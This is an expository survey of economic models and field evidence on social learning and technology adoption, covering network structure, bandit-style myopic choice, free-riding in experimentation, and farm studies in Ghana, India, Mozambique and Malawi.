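In Zollman's model, researchers see each other's results. Someone considering a new brand of electric car may see only that a neighbour drives one, but she can test the car before buying. *Learning Dynamics in Social Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2021) models this situation and derives the whole adoption curve as well as the long-run outcome.

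A product is either good or bad. Each person starts to need it at a random time between 0 and 1, and sees which of her neighbours have already adopted it. She can then pay to inspect it, which shows for certain whether it is good, and she adopts it only if it is. One neighbour who has adopted is therefore proof that the product is good, so she adopts without inspecting. If no neighbour has adopted, she becomes more pessimistic, and inspects only if this costs less than the chance she gives to the product being good. (A good product is worth 1 to her.)

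Suppose people initially think a product has a 50 percent chance of being good, and inspection costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. John has no neighbours, so he inspects half the time. Iris sees only John and arrives at the end. If the product is good, there is a 50 percent chance that John has adopted it, in which case she does too. If he hasn't, she lowers her estimate of the chance that it is good to one third, and inspects one third of the time. Her chance of adopting a good product is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3, or 67 percent, compared with 50 percent for John.

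In general, let y be the probability that at least one of her neighbours has adopted a good product by the time she arrives. She then adopts it with probability

1 − (1 − y)(1 − F(π))

where π is her confidence in the product after seeing no adopters and F(π) is the share of people whose inspection costs are lower than that. In the example this simplifies to 1/(2 − y).

To get the adoption curve, we also need to know how y depends on the network. Suppose everyone sees d others, links run one way only, and no two neighbours have a source in common. If a share x of people have adopted a good product, the probability that none of the d neighbours has is (1 − x)^d. In the example, adoption therefore grows at the rate

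x′ = 1/(2 − y), with y = 1 − (1 − x)^d

This is a single equation, however large the population. In an arbitrary network, we would have to track which combinations of neighbours had adopted, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of people. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn avoid this by studying very large random networks in which people know their neighbours but not their neighbours' neighbours. Such a network looks like a branching tree from any one person's position.

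### Why tree-like links inform better than clusters

The table gives y in the same example for someone who arrives at the end. The higher y is, the more she learns from her neighbours.

| Whom the newcomer sees | Chance that she sees an adopter if the product is good |
|---|---|
| One person who sees nobody | 50% |
| One person in an endless one-way chain | 59% |
| Two people who see nobody | 75% |
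| Two people, one of whom sees the other | 71% |
| Her two neighbours in a triangle, where all three see each other | 62% |
| Her two neighbours in a very long ring, with links both ways | 78% |
| Two people in a one-way tree where everyone sees two others | 90% |

Two direct neighbours are more useful to a learner than one neighbour with an endless chain of people behind him. Someone two steps away can affect her only if he arrives before the person between them, which happens half the time. For someone three steps away, he and the two people between them must arrive in order, farthest first, and the chance of that is one in six.

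Links that run both ways are less useful than one-way links. Suppose Ann and Ben see only each other. By the time Ann arrives, Ben can't have seen her adopt, because she wasn't in the market yet. Ben didn't know this, so he took it as a bad sign that she hadn't adopted and was less likely to inspect. The chance that he has adopted a good product by the end falls from 50 to 43 percent, and Ann learns less from him.

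Clusters do harm in a similar way. A newcomer needs only one of her neighbours to have found out that the product is good. Suppose she has two neighbours who watch each other. If one hasn't adopted, she depends on the other, but he is less likely to inspect the product because he sees that his neighbour hasn't adopted it. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn prove that clustering reduces both learning and welfare when everyone keeps the same number of links.

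People may also fail to notice that their neighbours know each other. They then overestimate how many independent chances there were for somebody to adopt, and become too pessimistic when nobody has. In the triangle, this lowers the chance of seeing an adopter from 62 to 58 percent.

When people have the same number of links, they learn more at every date in the tree-like network, so they don't have to choose between speed and reliability. Adding links can still do harm if it makes the network more clustered. Suppose inspection always costs at least 0.2. In a very large complete network, people who see no adopters soon become so pessimistic that nobody inspects. A good product would have had an adopter by that point with probability 75 percent, so it fails a quarter of the time. In a very large tree-like network where everyone has many links, people learn almost perfectly, because most of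 their neighbours have separate sources of information.

These results have exceptions. In a two-way network, people with many links are overrepresented among everyone's neighbours, so two-way links could be better than one-way links if half the population had one link and half had a hundred. More information raises adoption only if inspection costs aren't too concentrated. If everyone were willing to inspect without seeing any neighbours, everyone would adopt a good product, but seeing neighbours who hadn't adopted would discourage some people. And if people sometimes adopt bad products, a link between two neighbours may help a newcomer.

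Clusters can help in Jonard and colleagues' simulations but do harm in Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model because people make different mistakes in the two. In the simulations, agents can see bad results and abandon the better option, so it helps to have a cluster that hasn't heard about those results. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, inspection is conclusive, so consumers never get a misleading result. They go wrong only by not inspecting, and clusters make them less willing to inspect.

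### What "more information" means

Adding information can mean several different things in these models, and the effects differ.

| What increases | Effect on speed | Effect on reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per person before each decision | Agreement takes fewer rounds | Higher, and sparse links lose their advantage |
| Links among the same people, who see results | Faster | Lower in hard problems if opinions are weak, otherwise about the same |
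| People in the network, who see results | Faster in a complete network, slower in a ring | Usually higher, unless opinions are weak or time is short |
| Links to people who have adopted, without clusters | Faster | Higher |
| People sampled at random by forgetful farmers who compare averages | Rare options spread more easily | Lower once samples are large enough to keep the worse option in use |
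| People sampled at random by newcomers who use Bayes' rule and know the adoption shares | Faster | Usually higher, though it can stay the same or fall when the better option changes |

Running more trials before each decision makes a group more reliable without requiring more trials in total. Rosenstock and colleagues found that groups need about the same number of trials to agree whether they run them in small batches or large ones. With small batches, people reconsider more often, and each time a short run of bad luck can persuade them to give up on the innovation. A farmer who can harvest only once a season can still collect a larger batch by waiting several seasons before deciding whether a crop has failed.

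## What is lost by not looking ahead

When Bala and Goyal's farmers abandon a good crop, the cause could be that they see only a few plots or that they choose without looking ahead. *Bandit Social Learning* isolates the effect of not looking ahead by letting everyone see every earlier choice and result. People arrive one at a time, choose one of two options, and leave. The title refers to bandit problems, which are repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs.

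### Why a complete record is not enough

Suppose a village has two unfamiliar crops, A and B, and people initially consider every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely for each. Three farmers have planted A, two with good harvests, and nobody has planted B. By Bayes' rule, a crop's expected success rate is (successes + 1)/(harvests + 2), which is 60 percent for A and 50 percent for B. The next farmer therefore plants A, and so does everyone after her until A's failures equal its successes.

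The random-walk calculation for a lone farmer, averaged over A's possible success rates, gives a 37.5 percent chance that nobody ever plants B. B is the better crop in nearly a quarter of those cases, so about 9 percent of the time the village never plants the better crop, even though every farmer knows the result of every harvest.

*Bandit Social Learning* proves that the chance that nobody ever tries the less promising option is at least the initial gap between the two options' expected success rates, which is 10 percentage points here. Beliefs don't drift on average under Bayes' rule, so the gap averaged over all possible cases stays at 10 points. In the cases where someone plants B, the gap has fallen to zero or below by then. The cases where nobody plants B must therefore bring the average up to 10 points, and since the gap can never exceed 100 points, they must make up at least 10 percent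 of all cases.

People can abandon the better option for good even if they start with some evidence about both. Suppose a village has had one harvest of each of two crops, one that succeeds 55 percent of the time and one that succeeds 45 percent, and each newcomer plants the crop with the higher average result so far. With probability 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20 percent, the better crop has failed and the other has succeeded. The better crop's average is then zero, and the other's always stays above zero because of its first success, so nobody plants the better crop again.

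When there are N harvests of each crop at the start and the crops' success rates differ by less than about 1/√N, the chance that nobody ever returns to the better crop is at least a constant times 1/√N. For success rates of 55 and 45 percent, this condition holds for up to about a hundred harvests of each crop. Within that range, quadrupling the number of harvests halves the lower bound on this chance, and beyond it the lower bound falls exponentially.

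Adding farmers doesn't remove the risk. They all see the same record, so they all lose interest in a crop at the same time, as the researchers in Zollman's model do in a complete network.

### Optimists, pessimists and a mixed population

People may not take averages at face value. *Bandit Social Learning* allows each person's estimate for an option to lie anywhere within √(η/n) of its average result, where n is the number of results and η measures how far people may stray from the evidence. If η is 1, an estimate based on a hundred harvests can differ from the average by up to 10 percentage points, and one based on four harvests by up to 50.

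Suppose the better crop has succeeded in 1 of 4 harvests and the other in 45 of 100. The table shows how different people would rate the two crops when η is 1.

| Type of person | Better crop (1 of 4) | Other crop (45 of 100) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes averages at face value | 25% | 45% | Other crop |
| Optimist | 75% | 55% | Better crop |
| Pessimist | 0% | 35% | Other crop |

Optimists are inclined to favour options with few trials, which a farmer who looked ahead would do deliberately. The chance that a population of optimists settles on the worse option falls exponentially as their optimism, η, rises, but it doesn't reach zero, because enough bad luck can outweigh any fixed amount of optimism. If the better crop succeeds in only six of its first 25 harvests, an optimist rates it at 44 percent and leaves it for one that reliably succeeds 45 percent of the time. η would have to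 rise with the logarithm of the number of people to keep the expected losses from growing in proportion to that number.

People who are pessimistic to any degree face the same guaranteed minimum risk of lasting failure as people who take averages at face value. In simulations with a thousand people and success rates of 55 and 45 percent, or 51 and 49 percent, lasting failures were common, and they were more frequent the less optimistic people were.

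A small share of optimists gives a population most of the benefit of everyone being an optimist. If one person in twenty is an optimist, the upper limit on long-run risk is the same as if everyone were, because the optimists' results eventually persuade the others. The upper limit on the population's early losses is about twenty times as high, because evidence on the neglected option takes longer to collect.

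This is why it helps when people's beliefs differ. Bala and Goyal's result relies on extremely confident people to protect a society in which everyone watches the same few plots. A very large population that samples at random can learn with less variety in beliefs. According to Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, Camargo showed in 2014 that such a population learns which option is best if each option initially looks best to some fixed share of people, however small.

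### When myopic choice succeeds

Myopic people do learn if they can find out enough about the alternatives from the option they are using. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies exactly when this happens for problems with a finite number of possible states. In the paper, "greedy algorithm" means myopic choice.

Learning fails when there is a decoy, a false state of the world in which some inferior option would be the best one and would have exactly the payoff it really has. People using that option never see anything that contradicts their mistaken belief.

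If the new crop in Bala and Goyal's village is good, the state in which it is bad is a decoy, because the old crop would be best in that state and its harvests would look the same. Villagers who plant only the old crop therefore can't learn that the new one is better. If the new crop is bad, there is no decoy, because anyone who keeps planting it finds out that it succeeds only 45 percent of the time. So the village can wrongly abandon a good crop forever, but it can't keep a bad one forever.

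Suppose that one of two crops succeeds 55 percent of the time and the other 45 percent, and farmers know these two rates but not which crop has which. A farmer who plants the worse crop for long enough learns that it succeeds 45 percent of the time, so the other must be better. Myopic choice then leads everyone to the better crop, and Slivkins and colleagues show that almost any sensible way of choosing would do the same here.

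They find that myopic choice fails in most of the cases they examine where everyone faces the same problem. It can succeed if people differ enough in ways that everyone can see, and if a simple formula relates those differences to results. For example, farmers with unusual soil then try crops that others avoid, and their harvests show how the crops would do elsewhere.

### Looking a few seasons ahead

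People usually choose more than once, so they have some reason to experiment for their own benefit. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) give each newcomer the full record and let her make several choices in a row before she leaves. They prove that if each person makes a fixed number of choices, however large, and each trial carries a small penalty, the population can still abandon the better option for good. This holds whether people care about the total of their results, only the best one or only the worst one.

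In Bala and Goyal's village, myopic farmers who start out 60 percent confident in the new crop give it up after three net failures, which happens to a good crop 55 percent of the time. They are then 45 percent confident, and one more trial would lower their expected success by half a percentage point. A success would only raise their confidence to 50 percent, so they would need several more seasons of good luck to profit from the trial. Farmers planning over two to five seasons would also stop after three net failures, leaving the risk at 55 percent. Farmers planning over six seasons would try once more, so the village would give up only after four net failures, and the risk would fall to 45 percent.

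Banihashem and colleagues leave open how the risk changes in general as people make more choices. They also remark that such failures can't happen among people who live for ever, because each could eventually learn the truth alone. But people may not think it worthwhile to keep trying for that long. Suppose a farmer will farm for ever and values each season's harvest at 95 percent of the previous season's. She gives up after five net failures, so she wrongly abandons a good crop 37 percent of the time. At 99 percent she gives up after nine, and the risk is 16 percent. She would never give up only if she valued future harvests as much as the present one.

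### Letting others do the experimenting

A lone farmer who looks ahead gets the full benefit of her own trials. In a village, she and her neighbours benefit from each other's trials, so she may prefer to wait while others bear the cost of experimenting. Economists call this free-riding, and it is a central theme of the literature on strategic experimentation, which grew out of work by Bolton and Harris in 1999 and by Keller, Rady and Cripps in 2005. In those models, however, a person may experiment more if a good result would encourage others to experiment.

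Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn used the model from *Experimentation in Networks* to study how free-riding depends on who sees whom. A new technology is either good or useless. People can work on it for as long as they like, and they see their neighbours' successes but not their effort. In one of the paper's examples, a person who works on a good technology succeeds once per period on average. Each success is worth 4 and each period's work costs 3. One success proves that the technology is good and therefore worth working on for ever, which adds 2 in present value.

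A myopic person counts only the immediate gain of 4, so she works on the technology only if she is at least 75 percent confident in it. A person who looks ahead also counts the future gain of 2, so she continues until her confidence falls to 50 percent. If everyone starts at 70 percent, myopic people never begin. A lone person who looks ahead does begin, but if the technology is good, she still gives up on it 43 percent of the time.

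When everyone in a group sees everyone else's successes, the last person to stop experimenting expects to learn nothing more from the others. She faces the same decision as someone working alone, so she stops when her confidence reaches 50 percent. The group therefore does as much experimenting in total as one person would and, like that person, misses a good technology 43 percent of the time, whether it has ten members or ten thousand. Its members are still better off than a lone person because they share the experimenting and finish much sooner.

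In an endless line, where each person sees the people on either side, news travels so slowly that everyone experiments, for about 0.18 periods each. Since the line has no end, somebody always succeeds if the technology is good, and the news eventually reaches everyone. But a person who has stopped without a success waits about three periods on average to see a neighbour succeed, and by then a payoff is worth only 22 percent of its original value.

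### The best density of links

The table gives each person's expected payoff in this example when people start out 70 percent confident. Everyone looks ahead except in the first row.

| Who sees whose successes | Expected payoff | Does everyone eventually learn if the technology is good? |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic people, in any network | 0 | No, because nobody starts |
| Nobody sees anyone else | 0.39 | No, each person gives up 43% of the time |
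| Very large group in which everyone sees everyone | 0.80 | No, the group gives up 43% of the time |
| Endless line | 0.80 | Yes, but slowly |
| Very many people who each see only one central person, who sees them all (payoff of the outer people) | 0.95 | Yes |
| Very large random network with an intermediate number of links | 1.20 | Yes, if the links aren't too numerous |

The fully linked group and the line do about equally well here, because the group learns too little and the line learns too late.

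The last figure, 1.20, is the benchmark Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn use to judge networks. A trial at the start costs 3 and has a 0.7 chance of a success worth 6, so it is worth 1.20 per period of work. If everyone could expect more than that by waiting, nobody would start, and there would be nothing to wait for. The worst-off person in any network therefore can't expect more than 1.20.

Large random networks approach this benchmark when each person has very many links but still sees only a tiny fraction of the population. News then takes a short time to reach everyone, and because of this delay each person is willing to experiment briefly at the start. With so many people experimenting, even brief efforts produce many successes.

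Eventual learning puts a stricter limit on the number of links. With the numbers above, the limit is about 3.2 times the natural logarithm of the population, which is 22 links in a population of a thousand and 45 in a population of a million. These figures are only rough guides, because the theorem concerns populations that grow to infinity. A population within the limit can eventually learn the truth and get close to the highest possible payoff. If people have more links than this, they still do well, but they may miss a good technology.

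A network with a small, well-connected core can't both reach the benchmark payoff and ensure that everyone learns the truth. When the core is one person, she doesn't experiment herself. She sees an outer person's success at once, but the others hear of it only when she has a success of her own, which takes about one period. This delay keeps the outer people experimenting, so they learn the truth, but their payoffs fall short of the benchmark. If the core contained many people, though still a tiny share of the population, news would travel faster and payoffs would reach the benchmark, but the outer people would experiment too little to ensure that everyone learns the truth.

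Dense links do harm in this model because people experiment less when they expect to hear from others. In Zollman's simulations the harm comes from spreading misleading results, but here a success is never misleading.

### Waiting to adopt

Free-riding takes another form when people can adopt only once. A patient considering a new operation can't try it for a week, but she can wait to hear how other patients fared. Frick and Ishii (2024), in *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners*, model a very large population of people who face this choice. The innovation is worth 1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and everyone starts with the same belief about it. People get chances to adopt at random times. News is public and arrives faster when more people are adopting.

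The kind of news that can arrive matters most. In a bad-news market, such as one for a new surgical operation, a serious complication proves that the innovation is bad, so hearing no news is reassuring. In a good-news market, a breakthrough proves that the innovation is good, so hearing no news is discouraging. Websites that list the best new films but not the worst create a good-news market.

Suppose people are 60 percent confident that an innovation is good, the only news it can produce is bad, and they discount the future at 10 percent a year. Adopting a good innovation is worth 1 and adopting a bad one is worth −1. For simplicity, assume that people can adopt at almost any moment and that all news comes from adopters. Adopting now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so waiting a year loses about 0.02. But if a breakdown reveals during that year that the innovation is bad, waiting saves them 1.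 Since the innovation has a 40 percent chance of being bad, waiting is worthwhile if a bad innovation has at least a 5 percent chance of breaking down publicly that year.

If everyone adopted at once, news would come so quickly that each person would do better to wait a moment, but if nobody adopted, there would be no news to wait for. So just enough people adopt to make everyone indifferent between adopting and waiting.

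As time passes without a breakdown, people become more confident in the innovation. They then lose more by delaying and are less likely to need the warning a breakdown would give. They will keep waiting only if any breakdown would come sooner, which requires more people to be adopting, so adoption accelerates.

| Years without a breakdown | Confidence that the innovation is good | Yearly rate at which a bad one would break down | Share who have adopted | Share who have adopted if news spreads twice as well |
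|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 67% | 0.10 | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 79% | 0.29 | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.96 | 20% | 10% |

If the whole population adopted a bad innovation, the public would hear of ten breakdowns on average in the fourth column and twenty in the last. In both cases the remaining people adopt in a rush just before the end of year eleven. If people could adopt only now and then, the rush would be more gradual. Once confidence was high enough, everyone would adopt at her next chance, and the curve would flatten as fewer people remained, completing the S shape.

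In a good-news market the adoption curve is concave, steepest at the start. A person willing to adopt now gains nothing by waiting, because news could only confirm her choice. So everyone adopts at the first opportunity until the lack of breakthroughs has lowered confidence too far, and then adoption stops. With 60 percent initial confidence and no outside source of news, it stops when confidence falls to 50 percent. Two times out of three, a good innovation has not produced a breakthrough by then, and nobody else ever adopts it. If critics or laboratories also produce news, a later breakthrough can start a second burst of adoption.

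Young's learning model also produces S-shaped adoption curves, but only if people need different amounts of evidence before adopting. Frick and Ishii's model produces them with identical people. Because both models can produce this shape, a better test of Frick and Ishii's explanation is their prediction that, in bad-news markets, a smaller share of people will have adopted by any given date if the community is larger or news spreads more easily.

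### The saturation effect

The last two columns of the table show what Frick and Ishii call a saturation effect. When news spreads twice as well, half as many adopters are enough to keep everyone indifferent between adopting and waiting, so half as many adopt. Confidence follows the same path for the first ten years. People gain nothing from the improvement, because each is indifferent at the start and adopting then is worth 0.2 however well news spreads.

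These people gain nothing by looking ahead. Myopic people would all adopt on the first day, and their expected payoff would also be 0.2. If people could agree that a tiny share of them would adopt first while the rest waited briefly for the results, nearly everyone would avoid a bad innovation, and the average payoff could come close to 0.6.

If chances to adopt are infrequent, better communication changes when people learn. They learn at the same rate as before at first, then more slowly because people hold off adopting for longer, and finally faster. For the typical person, the gains and losses cancel out. Someone more impatient than the rest gives more weight to the losses, which come first, and so ends up worse off.

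The effect appears only in bad-news markets where some people are already holding back. If communication is so poor that everyone adopts at the first chance, better communication makes people better off. Better communication also helps in good-news markets with some outside source of news, and it helps myopic people, who never hold back in the hope of hearing more.

### Steering what newcomers see

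If neither myopic nor patient people experiment enough, someone who controls the information could try to get them to experiment more. *Bandit Social Learning* traces this idea to Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) and Che and Hörner (2018). A platform sees every result but shows newcomers only a recommendation. Because a newcomer doesn't know which results led to it, the platform can sometimes persuade her to try an option she would reject if she saw all the results.

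Suppose every farmer in a village would get the same yield from a given crop. Crop A yields either 40 or 80 sacks and crop B either 20 or 90, and all four combinations are equally likely. The expected yield is 60 for A and 55 for B, so the first farmer plants A.

When the record is public, the second farmer tries B if A yielded 40. If A yielded 80, nobody ever tries B, even though there is an even chance that it yields 90. So in a quarter of all cases, every later farmer harvests 10 sacks a season less than B would have given.

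Now suppose that an adviser sees the first harvest and tells the second farmer only which crop to plant. The adviser always recommends B if A yielded 40, and does so 60 percent of the time if A yielded 80. The farmer knows this policy. When she hears "B", she works out that A's expected yield is

(40 + 0.6 × 80)/(1 + 0.6) = 55

B's expected yield is also 55, so she has no reason to disobey. If the adviser recommended B any more often after a yield of 80, she would refuse.

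The third farmer is easier to persuade. The adviser recommends the better crop if both yields are known by then, and B if it is still untested. When the adviser recommends B to her, he has most likely found that B is better, so she gains on average by following the advice. By the end of the third season someone has always tried B, and every later farmer plants the better crop.

Under the scheme, the second farmer gets 7.5 fewer sacks on average than with a public record, and the third gets 3.5 fewer. Each later farmer gets 2.5 more, so by the eighth farmer the village has more sacks in total.

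The scheme works only if the second farmer cannot see or ask about the first harvest, because she would ignore the advice if she learned that A yielded 80. She must also believe that the adviser will stick to the policy and has no interest in selling crop B.

Some options are too unpromising for any recommendation to help. If B had only a one in four chance of yielding 90, its expected yield would be 37.5. A yields at least 40, so no one would plant B, whatever hint they received about the first harvest.

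Other researchers have studied keeping the record public and paying people to experiment. In this village, the adviser could offer one farmer 25 sacks to try B after A had yielded 80, enough to cover her expected loss. Alternatively, a platform can show each newcomer only some earlier people's results, so that a single run of bad luck doesn't put everybody off. *Bandit Social Learning* describes a scheme by Immorlica and colleagues in which the platform decides who sees whose results, then lets people choose for themselves.

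## What field studies and experiments show

Models of social learning make assumptions about what people notice and how they react to it, and economists have tested several of these assumptions on working farms. The most basic one, that people respond to their neighbours' results, is among the hardest to test. If two farmers on adjoining plots both cut back on fertiliser, one may have learned from the other, or the same dry spell may have affected them both.

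### Pineapple growers in Ghana

Conley and Udry's *Learning About a New Technology* (2008, published in a journal in 2010), the study of pineapple farmers that Banerjee and Fudenberg drew on, tried to tell these two explanations apart. It followed three villages in southern Ghana where farmers were moving from maize and cassava to pineapple for export to Europe. The share of farmers growing pineapple rose from under 10 percent in 1990 to more than 46 percent in 1997. From 1996 to 1998, interviewers visited 180 households about every six weeks and mapped their plots.

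Conley and Udry studied growers' disagreement about how much fertiliser pineapple needed. The growers already knew that the crop was worth planting.

To find out who learned from whom, the interviewers gave each farmer the names of seven people, picked at random from the survey's households in his village, and asked about each one whether he had ever gone to that person for advice about his farm. Conley and Udry counted two farmers as linked if either said yes. The median farmer had two links, though he may have had other advisers, since he was asked about only seven people. Still, farmers clearly did not consult everyone. Only about 6 percent of the possible pairs in a village were linked among people who grew no pineapple, compared with over 20 percent among experienced pineapple growers.

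Pineapple has no strong season in this area, so some farmers are planting while others harvest. A typical farmer in the data planted a plot, saw one adviser's harvest, and then planted again. Conley and Udry asked whether that harvest changed how he planted the second time. They counted a harvest as good news if the adviser's profit beat the median on nearby plots that had received similar treatment at about the same time. After good news, the farmer should move his fertiliser use towards the adviser's.

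The data contain 107 such pairs of plantings, by 47 farmers, and the farmers moved towards the amounts that had done surprisingly well. An increase of one standard deviation in the measure of good news was associated with a change of about 4 cedis' worth of fertiliser per plant, which is more than the typical fertiliser user spent on a plant. (A dollar bought about 2,000 cedis.) The median chance that a farmer would switch between using some fertiliser and using none was 13 percent, and one standard deviation more bad news about his own previous choice raised it by 59 percentage points.

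Only growers who had taken up pineapple in 1994 or later reacted to good news, as we would expect from Bayes' rule. The farmers in Bala and Goyal's model count every harvest equally, but these newcomers responded to the results of experienced growers and of farmers about as rich as themselves. They showed no clear response to the results of other newcomers or of farmers in a different wealth group.

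### Learning or shared weather

Soil moisture, weeds and pests vary from one part of a village to another and persist for months. If conditions on one hillside favour heavy fertiliser use, a farmer there may use more and do well, and the farmer next door may then use more too, without either having learned anything.

Conley and Udry dealt with this in two ways. First, they adjusted for changes in growing conditions. As a proxy for these changes, they used the difference between average fertiliser use on plots within a kilometre over the months before each planting and the farmer's own previous use. This adjustment can separate learning from shared conditions only because some advisers live far away and some near neighbours are not advisers. The effect of advisers' results remained after the adjustment.

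Conley and Udry then applied the same method to maize and cassava, which these villages had grown together since the 1930s. Farmers have nothing left to learn about how much labour that mixture needs, so a sound method should find no learning. When they used the advice links, good news from advisers had almost no effect on the labour a farmer put in. When they instead treated the people with plots near his as his advisers, they found a large and statistically significant effect, about a third of average labour use. That effect can only reflect shared conditions. Researchers without data on who talks to whom often have to use distance instead, and in this case they would have wrongly concluded that farmers were learning from each other.

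Young could not test social learning in hybrid corn as directly as this, because he had only the dates on which farmers adopted it. Conley and Udry also knew the harvests that farmers could have learned from.

Learning did not always lead the growers in the right direction. About a quarter of the farmers increased their fertiliser use after good news about higher amounts, and their profits rose by an average of 122 cedis per plant. About as many cut back after good news about low amounts, and their profits rose by only 62 cedis. Conley and Udry believe that the second group made a mistake, partly because nearly every grower was using fertiliser when the researchers returned some years later. The farmers who cut back had responded to a lucky harvest, as people in the models often do.

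The evidence is limited to 47 people who had all chosen to grow pineapple, and they may be better at learning from others than the neighbours who had not. It covers only how much fertiliser to use, because too few people took up pineapple during the survey to study the decision to grow it. Farmers also choose their advisers, so Conley and Udry checked the result by replacing the reported links with links predicted from other characteristics of each pair of farmers. Newer growers still responded to good news.

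A maize-seed project described by UC Davis separates learning from imitation in another way. The researchers recorded how many people in each farmer's network had experience with the new hybrids and what those people could tell her about the seed. A farmer who wants to be like her neighbours should respond to the number, while one who is learning should respond to the information.

### Neighbours with different land

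A farmer can learn from a neighbour's harvest only if the crop would do about as well on her own land. Munshi (2004), in *Social learning in a heterogeneous population*, tested this with the new varieties of wheat and rice that spread through India during the Green Revolution. Growing conditions varied more in the rice regions, and the new rice was sensitive to features of a farm that other people could not observe. Wheat growers responded strongly to their neighbours' experience, but rice growers did not and instead experimented more on their own land.

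Some simple arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that luck moves a single harvest up or down by a standard deviation of 10 sacks. The average yield of a new variety also differs from farm to farm, with a standard deviation of 2 sacks for wheat and 10 for rice, for reasons nobody can see. If a farmer could watch an unlimited number of neighbours, she would learn the average yield across all farms exactly. She still wouldn't know how far her own farm was from that average. The neighbours' harvests would then be worth as much to her as

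σ²/τ²

harvests of her own, where σ measures luck and τ measures the differences between farms. For wheat this is 100/4, or 25 harvests. For rice it is 100/100, so all the neighbours in the world would tell her as much as one trial on her own plot. With nine neighbours, she gets the equivalent of about six harvests of her own for wheat and less than one for rice.

If the differences were visible, a farmer could allow for them, as Wolitzky's farmers do when they can see the soil a harvest came from. But Conley and Udry found no significant evidence that the pineapple growers paid more attention to people with the same type of soil.

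Munshi's contrast between wheat and rice fits the theory well, but the two crops mostly grow in different regions, which might also have differed in irrigation, credit or the quality of official advice.

### Waiting for somebody else to try it

Conley and Udry assume that pineapple growers choose myopically. The assumption has some support, because the growers they interviewed explained their fertiliser choices overwhelmingly by what the current planting would earn. Experimenting was also expensive. Because European buyers wanted fruit that ripened all at once, so that exporters could fly it out on a single day, a grower had to treat a whole plot alike and could not test a new amount of fertiliser in one corner.

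Sunflower farmers in Mozambique seem to have behaved differently. *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique* (Bandiera and Rasul, 2006) compared farmers' decisions to plant the new crop with those of their family and friends. Having more adopters in her network made a farmer more likely to plant sunflower when few people in it had adopted, but less likely when many had.

Free-riding could produce the downward half of this curve. The forward-looking farmer who was 48 percent confident in the new crop had reason to try it, because she would give up 0.2 of a percentage point and could expect to gain 0.3 from seeing the harvest. If a friend is already growing the crop this year, she can gain the same 0.3 by watching the friend's harvest, without giving up anything. Planting it as well would raise her gain to about 0.4, but she would give up 0.2 to get it, leaving about 0.2,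 so she does better to wait.

The upward half fits learning, since a farmer who has heard nothing about sunflower has no reason to plant it. Bandiera and Rasul also found that farmers who knew more about the crop were less sensitive to other people's choices. This makes simple conformity a less likely explanation, because a farmer who only wanted to fit in would follow her friends no matter how much she knew.

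It is still hard to be sure that the farmers were waiting for information. Family and friends resemble one another and share land, weather and contacts, so their choices may move together for other reasons. Bandiera and Rasul found that choices were more closely related among family and friends than within networks based on religion, which could reflect either better information or greater similarity. The fall in adoption when many friends already grow the crop might also have nothing to do with information. If friends sell in the same small market, for example, the price may be lower when many of them grow the same crop. To show that people wait for information, researchers would have to change only what those people expect to learn from others.

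### Whom to tell first

Because researchers can't easily change who a farmer's friends are, they instead vary which of her friends hears about a new method. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, did this with pit planting in 200 villages in Malawi. Farmers there traditionally plant maize on ridges or flat ground. Pit planting means putting the seed in a shallow pit, which holds moisture and fertiliser around the plant. Only 9 of about 4,000 farmers were using pits beforehand, and the method raised yields by an estimated 44 percent among the farmers who learned it in the experiment.

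In each village, a government agent trained two farmers. The experiment varied only how the two were chosen, with fifty villages for each of four methods. In the first group of villages, the agents chose as they normally would. For the second and third groups, the researchers used a survey of who consulted whom about farming, which reached more than 80 percent of households. They picked two well-connected farmers in the second group, and one well-connected farmer and one on the edge of the network in the third. In the last group, they picked two farmers by where people lived, on the theory that people talk to those who live near them.

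| How the two farmers were picked | Villages with another adopter, year 2 | Villages with another adopter, year 3 | Share of other farmers adopting, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' usual choice | 42% | 54% | 7.5% |
| By where people live | 53% | 73% | 9% |
| One central, one on the edge | 58% | 73% | 8% |
| Two central | 67% | 85% | 11% |

The method of picking mattered mostly for whether adoption started at all. The middle columns show a large gap. In nearly half the villages where agents made the choice, nobody else in the survey had taken up pit planting after three years. The differences in the last column are too small to distinguish from chance, and the third-year figures come from only 141 of the villages.

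Small survey samples only partly explain this result. Beaman and colleagues interviewed about 24 randomly chosen households per village. If 7.5 percent of farmers in every village had adopted, a sample of 24 would include no adopters about 15 percent of the time (0.925^24). But 46 percent of the villages with the agents' choice had none. Adopters were concentrated in some villages, and the method had stalled in the others.

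Beaman and colleagues explain this by supposing that many farmers need to hear from two informed people. Learning a method takes time, and asking about it may expose a farmer's ignorance, so she won't have a conversation that she expects to leave her unpersuaded. In their example network of eight farmers, 70 percent of the possible pairs of trained farmers would inform everyone within two rounds of conversation if one informed contact were enough. If farmers need two, 40 percent of the pairs would inform nobody else, and the best pairs would reach only three of the other six farmers.

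The farmers' own reports offer some support. After a year, people linked to both trained farmers were 8 percentage points more likely to have heard of pit planting than people with no link, against a base of 22 percent. Those linked to one trained farmer were no more likely. In the second year, 4 percent of farmers without links used pits. Links to both trained farmers added about 4 points, and a link to one added about 1. That last difference could be chance, and it disappeared in the third year as the method spread to people with no direct link. Beaman and colleagues say it is hard to tell a need for two contacts from other reasons why central farmers might do better.

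Pit planting works well on flat land in dry areas, so well-connected farmers were likely to get encouraging results, and the danger was that nobody would hear about those results. This could explain why the study's result also seems at odds with the Royal Family example, where bad luck on a few famous plots can mislead everyone.

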